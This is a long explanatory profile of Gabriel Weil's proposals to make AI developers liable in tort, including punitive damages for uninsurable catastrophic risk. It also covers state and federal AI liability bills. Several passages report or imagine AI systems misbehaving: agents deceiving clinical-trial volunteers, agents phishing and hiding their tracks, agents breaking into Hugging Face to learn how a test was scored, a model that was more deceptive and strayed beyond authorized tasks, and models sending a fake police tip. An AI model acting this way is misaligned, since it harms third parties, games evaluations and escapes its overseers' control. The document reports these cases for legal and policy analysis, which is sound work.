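# Gabriel Weil's commentary on AI governance, on X and in print

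## Who is Gabriel Weil, and what idea runs through his commentary?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes about who should pay when artificial intelligence does harm. He argues that the companies that build and release the most capable systems should pay for the injuries those systems cause, and also for much larger disasters that the systems risked causing but, by luck, did not. He would do this through tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for money, as in suits over car crashes, botched operations and faulty products.

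Weil's reasoning comes from ordinary economics. A company that sells an AI system and the customers who buy it share the benefits, while much of the risk falls on people who took no part in the sale. Economists call such a cost an externality, and they expect businesses to take too much risk when the price doesn't include that cost. Weil wants the prospect of a lawsuit to add it to the price. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he wrote that liability should be the centerpiece of AI governance, though he conceded that it cannot supply public goods by itself. His example, in the Noema magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* (2024), is safety research, which helps everyone but which no single developer has enough reason to fund.

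### From carbon taxes to AI

Weil came to AI governance from climate policy. The Institute for Law & AI's profile, *Prof Gabriel Weil*, lists earlier jobs at the Climate Leadership Council and the White House Council on Environmental Quality, and a master's degree in environmental law as well as a law degree. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an April 2024 podcast interview, he told the host, Daniel Filan, that he had known about AI risk for over a decade through loose ties to the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities, which took up the subject early. He said he had thought of it as a technical problem with no obvious role for a lawyer.

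That changed in the summer of 2023, when he took a fellowship at PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a program whose fellows mostly come from outside computer science. He was the only lawyer among 15 to 20 fellows. He then wrote an 80-page law review article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. His later essays and testimony apply its argument.

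Weil supports a carbon tax but does not propose a similar tax on AI, and his reason explains much of what he does propose. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can tax emissions by the ton, but no flood victim can trace the flood to one emitter. He thinks AI differs on both counts. A particular system injures a particular person, who knows whom to sue. But there is no comparable unit to tax, because two models of the same size can pose very different risks depending on how much care their makers took. He would rather tax misalignment, the tendency of a system to pursue ends that neither its makers nor its users intended, but he thinks courts can assess it far better after an accident than a tax office can before one.

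When Weil gave a talk at Harvard in February 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) described him as an associate professor at Touro, a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI and a board member of Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS). He also regularly advises legislators and has worked on liability bills in Rhode Island and New York.

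Weil posts on X as @gabriel_weil, a handle he gave on AXRP as one way to follow his work. The views described here come from his interviews, essays and testimony, which do not reproduce his posts. These sources don't show how often he posts, whom he argues with on X, or whether he is blunter there than in print.

### What an injured person has to prove now

In most accident suits, the person suing has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Weil's usual example is an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a smaller car would have been enough.

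Under strict liability, you must pay for harm even if you took care to prevent it. The rule applies if you blast rock with dynamite and the rubble hits a neighbor, or if your pet tiger bites someone. Courts use it in only a few situations, including "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when everyone involved is careful.

Under either rule, the victim normally receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss. Courts may add punitive damages if the defendant was malicious or reckless, partly because compensation alone may deter too little. Suppose a factory knowingly dumps a solvent that sickens ten families equally, and only one of them learns the cause. If the factory compensates only that family, it pays for a tenth of the harm it did, and dumping may still be cheaper than proper disposal. An award of ten times the family's loss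 makes the factory pay for all of the harm.

Weil argues that these rules leave two gaps when applied to AI. The first is that victims must prove negligence. In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), addressed to a Rhode Island House committee, he predicts that courts will ask whether a developer skipped some well-established safety technique that would have prevented the injury. For the powerful systems he worries about, an adequate technique may not exist yet. Not building or releasing the system would also have prevented the injury, but he explained in a 2024 forum post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that current law does not count this as a reasonable precaution. So a company that ran all the standard tests, then released a model whose safeguards its own engineers expected to fail, would probably owe nothing if a user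 got past those safeguards to run a huge internet scam.

Weil doubts that products liability helps much with this problem, although lawyers often describe it as strict. It covers commercial sellers of products, which leaves out free models and much software that companies provide as a service. Its one nearly strict branch deals with manufacturing defects. The AI equivalent would be something like shipping a copy of the model with the wrong weights (the numbers that training produces), which is not the harm people fear. For a defective design, the victim generally has to show that a reasonable safer design was available, so the same difficulty arises.

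The other gap is that punitive damages are too limited. They require malice or recklessness, so a victim who proves only ordinary negligence, or who wins under strict liability, cannot get them. The Constitution's due process clause limits how far they can exceed the compensatory award. And Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that might have happened but did not.

Those limits would matter less if developers could pay for the worst harm they might cause. Extinction would leave nobody to sue, but even a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much greater the harm is. Weil told Filan that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, which Filan calculated would cover roughly a thousand deaths at the $10 million per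 life that US regulators use. Weil calls the risks beyond that amount uninsurable and believes they account for most of the expected harm from AI. A reader who thinks catastrophe is extremely unlikely can accept his complaint about negligence and still see little need for new punitive damages.

### The remedy

Weil starts with strict liability, under which a victim would not have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Judges could impose it by classifying the training and release of unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, though other scholars dispute that classification. He does not expect judges to do this unprompted. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a July 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that judges would find it weird to put a kind of software development in that class. He would also prefer a statute because courts can only decide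 cases as they arrive and can't announce a rule in advance, while developers change their behavior because they expect to have to pay. If AI advances quickly, the decisions that matter most could come before the first lawsuit is over.

He would also require developers to carry liability insurance. The required coverage would increase with the system's dangerous capabilities, both those the developer expects before training and those found in testing before release. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the system could plausibly do and set the coverage to match. The developer could go ahead if it found an insurer willing to sell it a policy it could afford.

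The insurance is meant to influence developers' decisions as well as protect victims. Liability gives developers who understand the risk more reason to care about it, but it has much less effect on those who think the risk is imaginary. Weil's example on AXRP was Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not believe in extinction risk from AI. An insurer loses money if it underprices a policy, so it brings a second, more cautious opinion into the decision. Weil admits that pricing these policies will take better methods of testing models than now exist. He also does not think insurance can replace liability. A company that owes nothing for harm has nothing to insure, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments to California about its *Joint California Policy Working Group* draft report, warned that insurance likely will not work without liability.

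Weil would use punitive damages to address the risk of harms too large to insure. He gives the example of an AI system that a drug company has put in charge of a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so, without being told to, it deceives or pressures people into taking part. Some of them fall seriously ill and sue. The system has revealed its misalignment while hurting a limited number of people, whereas one with longer-term goals and a better grasp of its situation might have behaved well until it could do something far worse. Weil would make the developer pay the patients for their injuries and also pay for the catastrophe it had risked. This would "pull forward", in his phrase, a liability that no court could enforce later.

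### What a near miss would have to cost

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $1 billion, but no court could collect the $10 trillion. Suppose the system also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that can reach court. For the developer to bear the full $1 billion when deciding whether to release the system, the smaller accident must carry $10 billion in punitive damages on top of the victims' compensation, since a tenth of $10 billion is $1 billion. The award looks out of proportion to the injury because nine times out of ten the accident doesn't happen and the developer pays no punitive damages.

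Weil gave the general version in a second forum post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024). The punitive award to one plaintiff, S, is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, here $1 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. If the smaller accident does $50 million of damage, CT is a tenth of that, or $5 million. CP/CT is then 10, and if the last fraction equals 1, the award is $10 billion, as before.

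The formula does what Weil wants only if CT is the expected figure from before the accident. But later in the same post he suggests that estimating CT is just a matter of adding up the compensable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT would be $50 million, the award would fall to $1 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $100 million, a tenth of the risk it created.

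The last fraction accounts for the possibility that preventing the small accident may do little to prevent the large one. A developer that finds its model deceiving patients could cheaply train away that behavior, ending the lawsuits without fixing the underlying misalignment that makes the model dangerous. Weil accepts that liability could push companies toward this, which is why he emphasizes elasticity, meaning how far the uninsurable risk falls when a developer takes steps to prevent a given injury. If measures that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity (EP) is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. EA is the average across all the compensable harms the system might do.

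For example, the invented system could have two possible accidents, each with a 1 in 10 chance of happening and each doing $50 million of damage. Without the last fraction, each would carry $5 billion in punitive damages. If the elasticity is 1 for the first accident and 0.2 for the second, averaging 0.6, the first award rises to about $8.3 billion and the second drops to about $1.7 billion. The developer's total expected bill is still $1 billion, but much more of it now comes from the first accident, whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely.

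With perfect information, this weighting would hardly matter. If a developer made its accidents rarer without making the catastrophe less likely, each remaining award would be larger, and its expected punitive damages would stay the same until it had eliminated compensable accidents altogether. But juries won't have perfect information, and a company will often be able to reduce the damages it pays by getting sued less. The weighting makes doing so save the company the most money where it does the most good. However, when only one kind of accident is possible, EP and EA are always equal, so the fraction is 1 however weak the link to the catastrophe. A court would therefore also need the stricter condition Weil stated in a reply under his first forum post, that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also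 reduce the larger risk.

It would also need a value for N. Weil wants juries to hear rival experts and decide what a reasonable person, knowing what the developer knew or should have known, would have estimated when the developer decided to train or release the system. Experts can use the accident to identify which routes to catastrophe to examine, but the estimate should not change because the accident happened. He isn't much worried about erratic juries. Developers respond to what they expect to pay, so awards can be noisy as long as they are not systematically too high or too low. That argument is reasonable, but there is no record of AI catastrophes against which to check for such a bias.

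The scheme depends on small accidents being much more common than large ones. In the Noema essay, Weil estimates that if there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. The hypothetical system has that ratio, and its $10 billion award matches the largest policies he says insurers write. If the smaller accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance instead, there would be only ten warning shots per catastrophe, and the award would have to be $1 trillion.

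## What does he say about AI bills and the fight between states and Congress?

In May 2024 Weil applied these ideas to SB 1047, a bill then before the California legislature. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced it that February to regulate frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level no developer had yet reached, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, called the bill an important first step. He approved of including the second group because better algorithms would let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

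A developer could claim an exemption if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had, or might develop, certain hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or do $500 million of damage in a cyberattack. Otherwise it had to adopt safeguards, including a kill switch, protection against theft of the model, and a written safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm.

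Weil thought the safeguards were worth having, but he objected that a developer that adopted them all might escape liability even if its model did enormous damage. The bill made developers liable only if they had skipped a listed precaution, so the state's attorney general might have to prove that the safety plan had not given reasonable assurance. That would be very hard if nobody had thought of a better plan at the time. Weil objected to the exemption for a similar reason: a developer that judged its model harmless in good faith, on reasonable grounds, would not have broken the law even if it was wrong. He wanted the company to pay for that mistake, since it knows more about the model than anyone else.

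He wanted strict liability instead, and he argued that the bill's own definitions helped show that building such models is abnormally dangerous, because it is both uncommon and highly risky. Hardly anyone trains models with 10²⁶ operations. If a model could plausibly do $500 million of damage and nobody knows how to make it safe, Weil thought it hard to deny that the risk is highly significant. His argument about risk is weaker than his argument about rarity, because a model can be capable of great damage and still be very unlikely to do any.

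He also wanted to change the financial penalties. He welcomed a committee's addition of punitive damages, but the bill didn't explain how to set the amount. He wanted it to reflect the uninsurable risk. The bill also capped civil penalties at 10% of the model's training costs (not counting labor) for a first violation and 30% for later ones, regardless of how much harm the model could have caused. If training cost $100 million, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million, even if the model had created a risk of a pandemic.

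The legislature passed an amended version by wide margins. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives the votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 32 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In July 2025, Weil said on The Cognitive Revolution that the final version would have changed liability very little, because it mostly wrote into statute the reasonable care that negligence law already requires. He thought it had provoked so much opposition because it covered misuse, which let critics ask whether a company that makes steak knives should pay for stabbings.

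### Rhode Island's attempt to close the gap

Weil helped write a Rhode Island bill that did not cover misuse, and he worked on a very similar one with New York state legislator Alex Bores. State Senator Victoria Gu sponsored the Rhode Island Senate version, S 358, and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the House version, H 5224. Testifying for the House bill in February 2025, Weil said it rested on the simple principle that if an AI system does something that would make a human liable, the victim should not be left without a remedy.

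In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so well that reasonable checking would not have caught it. The user is not liable, because they neither intended the thefts nor could have foreseen them. The victims can sue the developer for negligence, but they may be unable to identify a precaution it should have taken.

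Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), the victims would instead have to prove that the agent's conduct caused their injuries and would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human had done it. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been. But the bill covers only injuries that would count as actual harm in a negligence case, which Weil described on The Cognitive Revolution as physical injury. Identity theft mostly costs people money, so it is unclear whether the victims in his example would qualify.

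Many torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer was thinking. For example, fraud requires an intention to deceive, and plenty of people doubt that an AI system can intend anything. The bill has the jury ask what it would infer if a human had acted the same way. If the jury would infer an intention to deceive, it must presume that the AI system had one too, unless the developer persuades it otherwise. The developer cannot rebut that presumption simply by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

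H 5224 uses the term "strict liability", but its rule is milder than the one for dynamite. A developer would escape strict liability by proving that its system had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. If a self-driving car hit a pedestrian whom a careful driver could not have avoided either, the developer would not have to pay under this rule. The rule is closer to the one for an employer, who must pay when an employee negligently injures someone on the job, even if the employer hired and supervised that employee carefully.

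The bill was also much narrower than what Weil had wanted in California. It protected only people who were not using the system, and it applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, or to models made by extensively retraining one of these. It did not require insurance or provide for punitive damages based on uninsurable risk, so it would have done little about the harms that worry him most. He thinks developers should sometimes be liable for misuse too, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that he and the legislators had chosen to leave misuse out. The principle that a company should pay when its system does something the user never intended is easy to defend.

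Weil said in the same interview that the technology industry had offered mostly generic objections, without engaging with how the bills worked. Gilrein's (2025) testimony for the industry group TechNet was more specific. He pointed out that H 5224 did not define "user of the model". He also argued that developers would be liable for harm from any model built on theirs, whatever other people had done to it, and that this would end large open-source models. He overstated that liability, because the bill excluded conduct that a user or modifier had intended or should have anticipated. But if someone made small changes to an open model and innocently broke its safeguards, the original developer could still have to pay, and would have no practical way to prevent those changes.

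TechNet asked the House Judiciary Committee to hold the bill for further study. The committee did so on February 11, 2025, the day Weil testified, and FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* lists no later action. A Senate committee also held the companion bill for further study that March, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358*. Weil said in July that neither the Rhode Island nor the New York bill looked likely to advance that year. He blamed the ordinary difficulty of passing legislation. He hoped to find a Republican sponsor in a conservative state, since he sees liability as a small-government way to handle risk.

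Carson tried again in February 2026 with a rather different bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026). It dropped both the size threshold and the restriction to victims who weren't using the system, so many more people could have sued many more developers. But it also made the human standard of care a complete defense, even against ordinary negligence claims. A company that carelessly released a system would owe nothing if the system did its job as well as a careful person. Weil had described the defense in roughly this way in July 2025, although H 5224 had applied it only to the new strict liability. No testimony from him on the 2026 version has turned up. The committee held that bill for further study too, on March 26, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052*.

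### Insurance and safe harbors

Newsom had asked a group of experts how California should govern frontier AI, and they published a draft report in March 2025. It suggested that encouraging insurance could make companies take more account of the harm they do to others. Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, a colleague at the Institute for Law & AI, replied to the draft in April that insurance depends on liability.

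They also did not think the state could solve the problem by making insurance compulsory. An insurer sets its premium according to what it expects to pay out. If the law protects a developer from lawsuits, the insurer expects to pay almost nothing, so a policy on a very dangerous model can be as cheap as one on a harmless model. Compulsory insurance would then give the developer no more reason to be careful.

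Weil and Arnold also warned against safe harbors, which protect a company from lawsuits if it takes certain steps. The draft recommended more transparency and more outside evaluation of models, and some commentators had proposed shielding companies that complied. Weil and Arnold noted that a company can already cite such steps as evidence of reasonable care. If the steps gave it complete protection, it would have much less reason to do anything else. They compared this to fossil fuels, where the science has been reasonably clear for decades, but that knowledge alone has not stopped companies from doing the damage. They conceded that liability can lead to excessive litigation in fields such as healthcare, where people often get hurt even when everyone takes proper care, and that there may be a case for limiting it there.

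Weil raised a related objection to SB 813, another California bill, which would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI developers and so give them some protection from lawsuits. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he could accept this for claims by users, who can decide which certifier to trust, but the protection also applied to claims by other people, who have no such choice. A self-driving car, for example, may have to trade a small risk to its passengers against a larger one to pedestrians. Many buyers would prefer a car that protects them, and a certifier that depends on the manufacturer's business has little reason to object. Weil suggested that he might support a version that limited the protection to users' claims and imposed strict liability on developers without certification.

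SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, relies mainly on disclosure. The law, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it adds no new liability for harm.

### The ten-year moratorium

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws into their budget bill. This would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* concluded that it would probably block state laws that imposed civil liability specifically on AI systems, a description that fits Rhode Island's bill. It was less clear whether the moratorium would cover general laws that only incidentally affect AI.

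Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, defended the moratorium in the online magazine AI Frontiers. He argued that making companies work out what dozens of states required of them would slow innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. He also thought it too early to rely on tort law, because society had not yet settled what it expects of AI. He doubted that judges and state governments had the expertise to apply liability consistently.

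Weil replied in the same magazine in June. He agreed that the technology is poorly understood and that governments know too little about managing its risks, but he thought both points favored liability. A legislature that orders expensive precautions makes companies pay for them immediately, so legislators must first agree that the danger is real. Under a liability rule, a company pays damages only if its system hurts someone, and it can use its own expertise to decide which precautions are worthwhile. People who disagree about the danger could therefore agree on the rule. This argument works better for ordinary compensation than for the punitive damages Weil proposes, which would require a jury to estimate the risks that experts disagree about.

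Weil responded to concerns about a patchwork of state laws by arguing that strict liability gives companies no list of requirements that could vary from state to state. A developer has the same reason everywhere to make its system safe. That is a good answer to the worry that a company might need fifty compliance programs, but states could still differ on who may sue and what counts as a defense. Rhode Island's two bills, introduced 13 months apart, differ on both. Weil says little in his article about smaller developers, though H 5224 would have exempted most of them by excluding models that cost less than $100 million to train.

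His main objection was that the moratorium would remove state laws without replacing them. Given Congress's record on technology, he did not expect it to pass replacements, and he wrote that the result would be "no accountability at all." This was an exaggeration if general negligence law would have survived, as R Street thought possible. But he also saw a case for a national liability law, which would be more consistent and which Congress could coordinate with requirements for insurance, testing and disclosure.

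Republicans were trying to pass the moratorium in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. In Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, Weil called the new funding a "fig leaf" and said the committee was still trying to coerce the states.

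On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin is poor evidence of support for AI liability. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed to a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. She backed out after the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work. Senator Ted Cruz, who had negotiated the compromise with her, then gave up and supported removal. The newsletter's author guessed that a moratorium on rules about extreme risks alone would have passed. The day after the vote, Weil was pleased but did not rule out another attempt at preemption, "maybe something narrower".

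### Liability reaches Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a narrower draft proposal that would bar states from passing laws aimed at the development of AI models, including laws that require testing before release (Insurance Journal, 2026). States could still regulate how people use AI. A liability law like Rhode Island's does not fit neatly into either category, because the harm happens when someone uses the system but the developer pays for it.

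By the fall, the Trump administration was itself arguing for liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making AI's creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety. He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thought existing liability law would do this better than new rules. Weil shares their preference for liability but disagrees about existing law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which describes Weil as a law professor at the University of Houston, reports his warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable under current law. Other legal experts pointed out that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent has acted on its own.

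That problem had become less hypothetical in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, put himself at odds with the White House and much of his party by calling for new AI regulation at a hearing on September 30. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Stanciuc reports that developers' liability would depend on whether they had failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

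Trahan released her own draft, the CLAIM Act, in October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims would therefore not have to prove the kind of failure that the Hawley and Murphy bill requires.

Weil warned about the gap in current law without endorsing either bill. On October 30, Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called for three changes to make AI companies answer for how their systems behave and for the catastrophic risks they create.

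## What does he say about AI companies and catastrophic risk?

Weil wants the law to hold AI companies responsible for catastrophic risks because he doubts they can restrain themselves, even when their leaders mean well. He explained this doubt on AXRP in April 2024, using as examples two companies whose founders had talked a lot about safety.

Weil said that OpenAI's founders were worried about AI risk, but that critics now accused the company of moving too fast. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had defended speed on safety grounds, arguing that if AI research slowed while computing power kept growing, someone could later use the surplus to make a sudden leap. But Altman also wanted $7 trillion to invest in more computing power, and Weil found the two positions hard to reconcile. OpenAI's directors had fired Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of those who had voted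 against him were gone. Weil concluded that nobody could totally rely on a company's internal governance.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Weil recalled statements that the company would build models near the frontier for safety research without pushing the frontier forward. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 amid claims that it beat all earlier models on a range of measures. Weil thought that even very well-motivated people were struggling to resist the pressure to build products to sell.

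The Anthropic example fits this diagnosis better than the OpenAI one. OpenAI's directors complained about Altman's candor and did not say that he had been reckless about safety. But their failure shows that a board can legally remove a chief executive and still be unable to keep him out.

Weil described the pressure on AI companies as a bet in which releasing a model gives a company a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. If the company is worth $1 trillion, that risk costs it $1 million on average, against an expected gain of $50 billion. The executives would die too, as Weil acknowledged, but that hardly changes the company's calculation. For the world, the same risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion at $10 million per life, without counting anyone who would have been born later. So the release is a bad bet for the world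 unless customers gain at least $30 billion more than they pay. Weil wants developers to be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world".

He also saw a strong case for antitrust exemptions that would let rival companies share alignment research and perhaps agree to slow down together. He knew the biggest companies would like this. Some people already suspected that AI safety was a ploy to protect those companies from competition, and he thought it useful to have a liability proposal that was plainly against their interests.

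### When a model fails its tests

At the end of the interview, Weil gave an example of the decisions he hoped to influence. He imagined that OpenAI had trained a model called GPT-6, that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found dangerous capabilities in it, and that other tests suggested it was misaligned.

The cheapest response would be to use human ratings of the model's answers to train away the particular behavior that the tests had caught. That would be easy but would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. For somewhat more money, the company could retrain the model from an earlier point in training. It could also go back further and add adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to handle them. The most expensive choice would be to accept that no existing method is good enough and wait for better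 ways of seeing what goes on inside a model or for a breakthrough in alignment theory.

Weil expects the staff to disagree about this, and he wants to strengthen those who argue for caution. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model carries $1 billion of expected uninsurable harm, which a cheap patch would not reduce. Thorough retraining would cost $300 million and cut the expected harm to $200 million. Under current law, the company saves $300 million by choosing the patch. If it expected to pay for the uninsurable risk through punitive damages, the patch would cost it $1 billion and retraining $500 million, including the remaining liability. The cautious engineers could then persuade even someone who cared only about profit. AI researchers call the extra cost of building a safe system an "alignment tax", here $300 million. Weil wants liability to act as a larger "misalignment tax",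 here the $800 million in expected liability that retraining would avoid.

He told the story again on The Cognitive Revolution in July 2025, and this time he was more generous to the companies. He didn't think any leading company would release a model against an evaluator's advice. He thought most would also reject the cheap patch, even though it might get the model through the test. But he questioned how much they would spend on the better options.

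In a similar case, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

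OpenAI gave up a planned release without facing the liability rules that Weil wants, so companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. But the decision also matches his 2025 prediction, and the law may have influenced it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reported that by August more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about a break-in by its agents. Weil's theory is mainly about what a company does next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). Shelving the earlier model is consistent with any of the four responses Weil described, including the cheap patch.

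### When one company's safeguard becomes everyone's duty

Weil said on The Cognitive Revolution that AI companies mostly want to be responsible and would probably adopt a cheap safeguard once someone had shown it worked. The host, Nathan Labenz, agreed about the frontier developers but not about the smaller companies that build products on their models. Labenz had cloned the voices of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Taylor Swift on several calling services, some of which had no safeguards on cloning. Weil replied that he had meant the frontier developers. He thinks ordinary negligence law works fairly well for the smaller companies, because they are doing normal software development.

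Labenz then asked whether every company that runs a powerful model now has to use something like Anthropic's filter, which blocks dangerous answers about biology. He remembered it as adding a single-digit percentage to computing costs. Weil said that one company's example would not be enough, but that if most of the industry used such a filter, leaving it out would be strong evidence of negligence. Following industry practice is not a complete defense, since a whole industry can be careless.

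He offered a formula from Judge Learned Hand as a rough guide. A company is unreasonable if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the harm it would avoid:

B < P × L

P is the reduction in the probability of harm and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a filter costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion outbreak by 1 in 1,000. The filter avoids $10 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs, so the company should use it. Courts rarely have such numbers, and the victim must still show that the filter would have prevented the injury. The formula also doesn't help a victim if nobody has invented the precaution yet.

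### Agents that go rogue

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

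A public interest nonprofit had already sued in September, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Both suits accuse OpenAI of a specific failure. Weil is more concerned about a developer that did everything its competitors do and had no warning. His preferred solution, which Porcaro also supports, is to treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous", an older term for abnormally dangerous.

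The Hugging Face case was one of several. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) noted that within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. Stanciuc reports that the White House told companies in October to report such incidents and fix any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

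Weil's October article in the online journal Just Security was about rogue agents, which he had also discussed in 2025 on The Cognitive Revolution. He imagined one agent that turns to phishing to make money for its user, which at least serves the user's goal, and another with its own agenda that scams people to fund its scientific experiments. He would hold the developer liable in both cases. But the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongdoing would not apply to the developer, because an AI system is not a legal person and so can't commit a tort under current law.

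Some cases are harder to classify. Labenz suggested a coding agent that is told to work as fast as possible. It opens 1,000 accounts to get around a request limit and crashes another company's service, and that company loses a big contract. Weil thought the other company might be able to sue for breach of its terms of service, or perhaps for negligence, but he called this an edge case. A milder version apparently happened in Australia, where, Axios reports, a man's agent allegedly broke into a gym's reservations and took somebody else's spot in a full exercise class he wanted to join.

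Nobody was physically hurt in either example, so the victims might not meet the physical-injury requirement that Rhode Island's 2025 bill kept. The same requirement could matter after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the known data loss was the answers to a benchmark, which Porcaro described as fairly benign. A law written for injured bystanders may therefore do little about hacking, which is what rogue agents have mostly done so far.

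Victims also have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Weil's example on AXRP was a driver who carelessly cuts you off and delays you by 30 seconds. If another car hits you two miles later, the first driver isn't liable, even though you would have missed the collision without the delay. Altman has talked publicly about misalignment, so he could hardly claim to be surprised by harm from a misaligned system. But nobody is likely to foresee exactly how it will happen. Courts usually ask only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, and Weil wants them to define that type broadly. A court would more easily find the harm foreseeable if the type were "AI agents break into computers" than if it were "agents taking a test attack a model-sharing site to find out how they will be graded".

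If one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it, Weil said, the victim might be able to sue all three. In most states the victim can collect the full damages from one of them, which can then recover shares from the others. He would let companies decide by contract how to divide most of the liability, but the developer of an open model has no contract with the people who later modify it. The Hugging Face case is simpler because OpenAI both built and ran the agents.

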